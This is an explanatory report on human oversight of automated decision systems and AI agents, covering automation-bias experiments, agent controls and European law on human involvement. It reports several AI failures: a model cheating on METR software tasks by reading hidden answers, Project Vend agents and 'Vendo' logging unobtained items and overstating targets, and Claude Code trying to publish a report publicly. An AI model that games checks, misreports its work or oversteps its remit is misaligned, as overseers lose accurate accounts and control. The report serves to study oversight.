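The recruiter can follow the software or pay a cost C, in time and effort, to check the candidate herself. Checking always gives the right answer. She therefore checks only when the software's chance of being wrong is greater than C. A higher *a* pushes the probability closer to 0 or 1, so she checks less often. If checking costs her a tenth of what a correct decision is worth to her, the model gives these results:

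| Precision (*a*) | Accuracy of the software alone | Candidates she checks | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

Moving from the first program to the second makes the final decisions slightly worse. The recruiter still benefits because she values the effort she saves more than the accuracy she loses, but the candidates gain nothing from her saved effort.

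Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 freelance recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at maths, the only thing the recruiters were supposed to judge. He randomly assigned the recruiters either no software or software that was more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% accurate. He told those with software how accurate it was. The recruiters got feedback on 12 practice applications, but none on the other 32.

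Recruiters without software were right 72.3% of the time, compared with about 75.4% for those with the 75% software and about 74.4% for those with the 85% software. The difference between the two software groups could easily be chance. The group with the worse software did better only on a second measure, which also took account of recruiters' confidence, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06). The difference in time was clearer. Recruiters with no software or the 85% software spent about 20 seconds on each application, while those with the 75% software spent about 30.

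The published averages also allow a rough estimate of what recruiters did with every 1,000 recommendations:

| | 75% software | 85% software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 250 | 150 |
| Recommendations that recruiters changed | 470 | 260 |
| Wrong ones they fixed | 240 | 80 |
| Right ones they spoiled | 230 | 180 |

On these estimates, recruiters caught nearly all of the worse software's errors but only about half of the better software's. Recruiters using the better software may have stopped paying attention, but its remaining errors may also have been harder to spot. In both groups, recruiters replaced many correct recommendations with wrong decisions. Even those with nearly perfect software changed about 15% of its recommendations and got about 85% of their decisions right.

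Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, would instead take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, because the 85% software would have beaten the recruiters who used it by about 11 percentage points. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The descriptions of the two programs differed only slightly, for example in whether the software had performed "well" or "very well", so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

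His advice makes sense when someone has measured the software's accuracy on the outcome that matters. The retailer hasn't done this for honest customers who never appeal, so it can't yet tell whether removing its reviewers would improve its decisions.

### A warning about bias wasn't enough

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct software they knew might discriminate. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

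The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional's pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third of the professionals decided without a model. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

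The professionals followed the two models equally often, but not very closely. Even when a model's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Still, the models changed the outcome. Professionals without a model favoured women overall. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

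Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice, rather than automation bias. Most would have earned more by following either model. A group can therefore distrust software and still absorb some of its bias. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

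Participants earned only a few euros, so the stakes were low. They also saw only six characteristics of each applicant, and real loan officers know more. Better pay might have made the participants more careful, but 12 pairs are too few to reveal a pattern of bias.

### When does adding a person help?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

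People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers do.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the contrast with the same design:

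| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. But organisations often automate a task once software does it better than their staff, and on these results that is when a reviewer is most likely to make decisions worse.

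The average is a poor guide to any particular workplace, because results varied widely between experiments. The AI systems also predate mid-2023. People in the experiments generally had to remake the whole decision. Researchers assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance in only three experiments. Those three showed a small average gain, but it could have been due to chance. A reviewer who checks only whether a photograph shows the right lamp might help even if she would be worse than the engine at judging whole claims.

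### Judges who don't follow the software

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on risk-assessment software. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, only some judges saw a tool's assessment of the defendant before deciding on release. They followed its recommendation 70% of the time but made about as many mistakes of each kind as the other judges. Another study found that such recommendations influenced judges less over time.

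This is good evidence against widespread automation bias in those courts, but it doesn't show that judges are good at catching the software's errors. If they had known when to follow the tool and when to ignore it, their decisions would probably have improved. A study of 62 judges did find that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, and they seemed to make better use of information such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although an address like that does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. The review isn't systematic, and most of its evidence comes from the United States.

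Judges may resist software more than people in some other studies do because they have years of experience and know facts that the software doesn't include. The stakes may also matter. A judge's wrong decision can take away a defendant's freedom or lead to another crime, while Dell'Acqua's recruiters stood to lose part of a bonus of up to $20. But experience doesn't reliably help people use software well. The more experienced recruiters made better use of the 75% accurate software than novices did, but worse use of the nearly perfect software.

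Time may matter too, because speed targets encourage people to agree with the software. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) makes the same point about public officials. He also describes his own research, in which people who had come to rely on direct answers from AI later missed even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

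People did relatively well in laboratory studies of crime prediction where they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in studies where they didn't. Real reviewers usually get only partial feedback. A judge never finds out whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended, and a refund reviewer hears nothing from an honest customer who gives up. Because expertise, stakes, time and feedback all differ between these studies, comparing them can't show which matters most.

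### What has changing the screen achieved?

One common proposal is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and were not evidently better at recognising its mistakes. The method also gives the organisation a useful record of what reviewers thought before the software could influence them.

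Another proposal is to require a reason for agreeing with the software as well as for overriding it, so that agreement is no longer the easier choice. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides the closest evidence. People doing a simulated flight task made fewer errors from automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. But having to enter a reason for every case is a weaker form of accountability, and a reviewer with 160 files to clear would soon start pasting in the same phrase.

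Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither explanations nor a display of the AI's certainty made a significant difference, though many designers had hoped they would help people decide when to trust it. According to Spatola, a Stanford analysis found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the answer. If someone has three minutes for a whole refund claim, an explanation of the refusal that takes five minutes to follow will probably not help.

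In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a screen for checking the work of an AI system that uses a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, participants often accepted wrong results when using the existing screen, which listed the system's steps at length. One participant added side dishes to a pizza order and believed the log's count of three items in the basket, although the website showed only two.

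The new screen showed the requirements of the task and the system's assumptions. Participants found errors faster (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly improved (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the answer was right (*g* = 0.85). These estimates are imprecise because the study had so few participants. Still, a company that measured only its reviewers' speed would have counted the new screen as a success.

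The study of clinicians suggests that people may pay more attention to each alert when there are fewer of them. But it measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they were right to accept them.

A heavy workload can also make oversight ineffective, even with a good screen. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. The researchers didn't measure how many errors participants caught with each approach.

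### How much of this applies to dashboards?

In nearly all the experiments, people looked at individual cases and decided whether to accept or change an answer. The findings on automation bias, explanations and displayed confidence therefore apply most directly to case reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

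Bainbridge's argument and the alarm guidance apply more closely to dashboards, because they concern people who monitor a whole process. But a control room shows temperatures and pressures with known safe ranges, and the operators' job is to watch them. An operations manager may glance at her dashboard twice a day, and it may be unclear what share of refund requests should be paid. None of these experiments tested how often such a manager notices a fault.

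Signal detection theory can still help her design the screen. During the lamp fault, the share of claims paid fell from 80% to 79%. If this share normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two percentage points, an alert for anything below 75% would go off on about 2% of days with the fault and 0.6% of normal days. Raising the threshold to 78% would trigger the alert on 31% of days with the fault, but also on 16% of normal days. No threshold works well, because the share paid is nearly the same on days with the fault as on normal days.

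A separate figure for each brand would show the fault much more clearly. If customers make 250 claims a day for this brand of lamp and 200 are honest, the engine normally pays about 200, but during the fault it pays almost none.

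## Do these controls work on AI agents?

A separate figure for each brand would reveal the lamp fault because the refund engine gives one of only three answers, thousands of times a day. An AI agent is not limited to a short list of answers. It is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, works towards a goal in a series of steps, such as searching a database, writing an email or making a payment, and uses the result of each step to choose the next.

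Suppose the retailer uses an agent to settle complaints. It can read orders, write to customers, and issue refunds or store credit. A customer's lamp arrives broken, and she asks for a replacement. The agent reads the order, gives her £40 in credit, sends an apology and closes the case. The log lists four steps, all of them permitted, but she didn't get the replacement she asked for. A reviewer can discover this only by comparing her letter with what the agent did.

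The same action can also be harmless in one place and damaging in another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company involving Claude Code, its AI programming agent. The agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website. An automatic check stopped it. A dashboard that counted uploads would have counted both attempts the same way.

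Logs are harder still to interpret when one agent passes work to another. If the complaints agent asks a payments agent to pay £40, the payments log shows a valid request but not what the customer wanted. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that a log can record every call and still not show under whose authority each action happened. Their paper proposes a design and includes no experiments.

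*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's work verifiable if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm its success, compliance with policy and important side effects. At the retailer, a courier's scan of a new lamp at the customer's door would count as such evidence, but the agent's own "resolved" mark on the case would not.

### What each control bounds

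Businesses mostly supervise agents with controls they already had:

| Control | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity dashboard | Nothing by itself | Whether the work it counts was finished or useful |
| Approval prompt | Actions that can't go ahead without a person's consent | Whether the person reads and understands the request |
| Spending or rate limit | The money spent or actions taken in a given time | Whether any single payment was sensible |
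| Restricted permissions | The tools, data and accounts the agent can use | How it uses the ones it has |
| Output target | Nothing; it encourages more activity | The quality of whatever it doesn't count |

If the complaints agent can spend at most £100 on a case and £5,000 in a day, the retailer knows the most it can lose before anyone checks the agent's decisions. But the agent could give £10 in credit to 500 people who wanted something else and stay within both limits.

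Restricted permissions, like hard blocks, work even when nobody is watching. An agent with no access to the price list can't change a price, however persuasive a customer is. But somebody has to decide in advance what the agent will need, and an agent that can only read orders can't settle many complaints.

Zhu and Cai also warn that having a takeover button available does not prove that control is effective. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their router at any time during those 45 minutes.

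### Approving a plan or an exact action

Many agents show a plan before they start. Suppose the plan is "refund everyone affected by the lamp fault", and the manager approves it with about 200 customers in mind. The agent then searches for orders, includes those for every lamp the retailer sells, and refunds 2,000 people, arguably without departing from the plan.

Approval tied to the exact action would cover one tool and its arguments, the details it needs to run. Here they would be £40 per order and a list of 200 order numbers. If the list grew to 2,000, the approval would no longer apply.

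*A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that turns a question in ordinary English into a database query and then a dashboard. The model proposes each action, but separate software with fixed rules decides whether to run it. An approval covers one tool with one exact set of arguments, so a changed query or date range needs a new approval. In ten tests with deliberately introduced faults, the prototype caused no external effects without approval.

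Wu and colleagues didn't test the tool with users, though it is meant for analysts and product managers who may not know SQL, the language of the queries. Someone who can't read SQL could approve the exact query that runs without knowing that it leaves out half the customers.

A plan in plain words is easier to judge, and people seem to judge it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Some probably reject plans because they would prefer a different design, not because they see a danger. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experienced developers then treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. The retailer could ask the manager to approve both the plan and the final list of payments, with the number of customers and the total cost at the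 top.

### An AI shopkeeper

In Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, through the company's messaging system.

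In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes some of Claudius's instructions. Claudius was told to make a profit and not to order much more than about 30 of each product. It was also told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. These rules limited its debts and stock, but none of the instructions he quotes set a minimum price.

The shop lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost. Anthropic reported that the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again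 within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and more controls. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers, and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to check every purchase. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. It also announced that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50% and that all financial decisions needed its approval.

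Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Several things had changed at once, including the model, so the results can't show which change was responsible. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Anthropic doubts that the chief executive, Cash, helped. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, which would have looked like a large improvement on a dashboard. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash also approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. In one message it congratulated Claudius on reaching 208% of a revenue target, although the shop had made only 17.7% of its target for the quarter. The message also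 understated the remaining gap by $63.55.

Other mistakes had little to do with margins or targets. Both agents were ready to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone work as a security officer at $10 an hour, and an employee pointed out that this was below California's minimum wage.

By June 2026 Andon Labs had agents running a shop and a café, with human staff for the physical work. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, doubted people could run the vending machine much better, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. The article also describes a less successful trial, in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent requests to an agent called Vendo. Vendo lost track of several orders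 and recorded items as obtained when it hadn't obtained them. It then ordered everything the night before the goods were due, and they arrived only just in time. A dashboard based on Vendo's notes would have repeated the false entries, but comparing the notes with suppliers' receipts would have exposed them.

### A target to double output

An output target can also apply to people who use agents. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the product.

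*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is an increase of about 46%, based on comparing changes in each developer's output with those of colleagues in the same months. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so even that figure is uncertain.

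He et al. found no sign that developers had split their work into smaller pull requests to raise the count, as Goodhart's law suggests they might have. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in the count.

The cost showed up in review:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
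| Pull requests that AI software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. If the 89% also held in early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold in a year. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. These changes did not affect the number the company had chosen as its target.

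The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But more lenient reviewers would also keep the merge rate up, and because reverts come later than the changes they undo, a growing volume of work lowers their share. Suppose 3% of changes are faulty and developers take six months to discover them. If the monthly volume grows from 100 to 300 changes in that time, three reverts make up 1% of the month's changes instead of 3%.

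Neither measure counts service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs rose faster than the number that added features. Without the company's fault records, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones introduced by AI. They consider the company an unusually favourable setting for AI, so other firms may gain less.

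Public software projects show a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that had no detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of it.

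### Does cheating count as success?

A target also needs a rule for what counts as finished work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, showed how much that rule can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

On some tasks the model cheated, for example by finding the expected answer in hidden code instead of working it out. METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

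| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same work. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

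A company that checks only whether an agent's code passes its tests is, in effect, using the rule in the last row. The complaints agent raises the same problem, even though it doesn't cheat. If the retailer counts closed cases, it will record the case of the customer with no lamp as a success.

### How often do people refuse?

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. These high rates don't prove that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would accept 98% of requests if 98% were safe.

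Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automatic check, in which another AI model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding them to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

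Anthropic sells the product and wants customers to accept the automatic check, so independent researchers should repeat the test. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so developers working on their own code may be more careful than they were.

The check did less well on subtler cases. Before releasing it, Anthropic tried it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The sample included some actions that employees had already caught and refused. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

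People can oversee an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. According to Blockchain News, it found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they seem to move from being a gate to a switch. This may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

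### Fewer prompts or less oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents push people out of the oversight role. The user has to pursue her own goal while following a fast stream of technical detail and judging each request as an expert would. She soon stops reading the requests and gradually loses the skill to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned about earlier automation. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses, and employers to rotate overseers and give them practice in doing the work themselves.

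The fall from 17% to 5% supports their point about fatigue. It happened within a single session, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. Their evidence for lasting loss comes largely from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with AI, so it is less certain how far it applies to supervising a business agent.

The opposing case is that people should make fewer decisions and give each one more thought. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those in its project, since a developer can undo the edits. The check examines riskier actions, and the user has to step in after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. At the retailer, software could compare each payment with the order and the courier's records, and send a person only large or disputed claims. If that left 35 claims a day, one reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each.

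Some evidence comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

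The automatic check also covers less than a good overseer would, because it looks only for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the agent's remit. A £40 store credit is none of these, so a similar check at the retailer would probably let the agent close the case of the customer who needed a lamp. Somebody still has to compare results with what people asked for, and fewer prompts could give staff time to do it.

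Whether they get that time depends on their managers. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests, each of which may need a review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers were already the bottleneck. If managers respond to fewer interruptions by raising the output target, developers will have more finished work to check in the same amount of time.

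## What does the law accept as human involvement?

A manager who raises the output target because her staff are interrupted less often leaves them less time for each decision. If somebody loses a job or is refused a loan because of one of those decisions, a court or regulator may ask whether a person really made it.

European law has two separate tests of human involvement. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the test is whether a person took part in a particular decision, while under the AI Act it is whether people can supervise the system. A company can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a delivery firm's software suspends couriers automatically while a well-trained engineer watches it and can stop it. She supervises the system, but she took no part in suspending any particular courier. A recruiter who carefully reads every application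 takes part in each decision, but she can't supervise the software that ranked the applications if she can't tell how it works or when it goes wrong.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similarly significant degree. Losing a job or a loan will usually count, but losing a £40 refund probably won't, so the imaginary retailer could leave most claims entirely to its engine. Automated processing can use any kind of software, even a one-line rule that closes every account rated below 4.5.

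Under Article 22's three exceptions, a company may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Safeguards still apply, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that two of the exceptions explicitly require a chance to contest the decision with a human being. Human involvement can therefore come before the decision, when it may take the decision outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a safeguard.

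An employer could try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "confirm". European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018. They want meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch authority took the same position in a 2025 draft, under which reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case warrants it.

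### SCHUFA and other people's scores

Sometimes one company runs the software and a person at another company signs the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation. It said that how it weighted the information was a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

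In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone counted as making the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. If the applicant asked SCHUFA instead, it could reply that it hadn't decided anything.

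The ruling doesn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". If a loan officer follows a score without thinking, the decisions are still automated, even if the score is right 99% of the time. An employer that buys performance scores from a software company and dismisses nearly everyone below a cut-off could face the same argument, although the Court was ruling on credit scores.

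### Uber's reviewers in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged a review that did involve people. Uber had removed several drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its software only flagged possible cases and that employees in a risk team then investigated and decided. A lower court accepted this in 2021.

In April 2023 the appeal judges disagreed. They found that Uber had not shown its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, and that the drivers had no proper chance to give their side first. A company with real reviewers can still lose if it can't show what they did. Useful evidence would include the files a reviewer opened, the driver's reply, and the reasons for confirming some flags and rejecting others.

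### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority went further in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later. It fined Uber €824,990,000 over how the company suspended and removed drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the law firm Hunton (2026), and was handled in the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

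Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. Reuters reports that it temporarily suspended drivers suspected of taking detours to inflate fares, or of accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Drivers with low ratings could also lose their accounts, sometimes permanently. CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, summarises the Dutch authority's finding in *Automated decisions* (2026) as a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about how it made the decisions.

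Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent removals, and that few drivers were affected, because low ratings led to only 126 removals in Europe in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out temporary suspensions, so it doesn't show how many drivers the software cut off. The authority hasn't published a total.

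Even a brief suspension can cost a driver a week's rent. But if the software detects good evidence that someone has stolen a driver's account, waiting for a reviewer could put a passenger at risk. Uber could have made both harms less likely by having staff on call to decide within minutes, though that would have cost more than leaving the suspension in place.

Uber has appealed, and the case was still open as of early November 2026. The Dutch authority says Uber has since changed its practices. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) expects the appeal to help clarify what separates a real human decision from a rubber stamp. It may do so only partly, because the main dispute is over whether a person was involved at all. But Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that any human review must be effective and able to change the outcome.

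In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, the new text would make clear that a company may leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it.

### Britain's test

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to predict or assess things such as a person's reliability. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

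The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers must actively check a recommendation rather than routinely apply it. They need the authority and competence to go against it. They must also weigh it alongside other factors, which they cannot do if they see only a score.

Failing the test has less serious consequences in Britain than in the EU. Mills & Reeve explains that a British company may now rely on its legitimate interests to automate a significant decision, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and get a human review. The firm adds that this doesn't mean Uber's process would have been lawful there.

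### Supervising a system under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. The companies that build them must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
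- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the organisation that uses the system has a separate duty to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

High-risk uses include sorting job applications, evaluating workers, influencing promotions and dismissals, and scoring individuals' credit. Refund claims and share trading aren't on the list. The Act also generally doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules people wrote, so the one-line rule about ratings could fall under Article 22 but not Article 14.

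Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk systems, one overseer could watch thousands of decisions, as long as she could actually understand them and step in.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the main high-risk uses, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, workers in the EU who are dismissed by an algorithm must rely mainly on Article 22 and employment law.

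### The Platform Work Directive

For people who find work through apps, the EU has combined the two tests. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The rule covers brief suspensions like those in the Uber case as well as permanent removals, and it protects both self-employed drivers and employees.

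Platforms must also supervise their systems as a whole. At least every two years, they must evaluate how automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives involved. They must employ enough staff to do this, with the training and authority to override the software. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. Platforms must not dismiss or discipline overseers for doing their job, which should help reviewers who fear that too many overrides will count against them.

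A worker who loses an account is entitled to written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give a precise and substantiated reply.

Few workers could use these rights when they were due to begin. A directive generally binds a private company only after a member state has turned it into national law, and the deadline for that was 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four states missed it. 444, a Hungarian news site, names the four in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted some parts of the directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found in late November that eight states, including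 Germany, hadn't published a draft. The Commission can take late governments to court, but workers in those countries still have to wait for a national law.

### What must a Californian reviewer corroborate?

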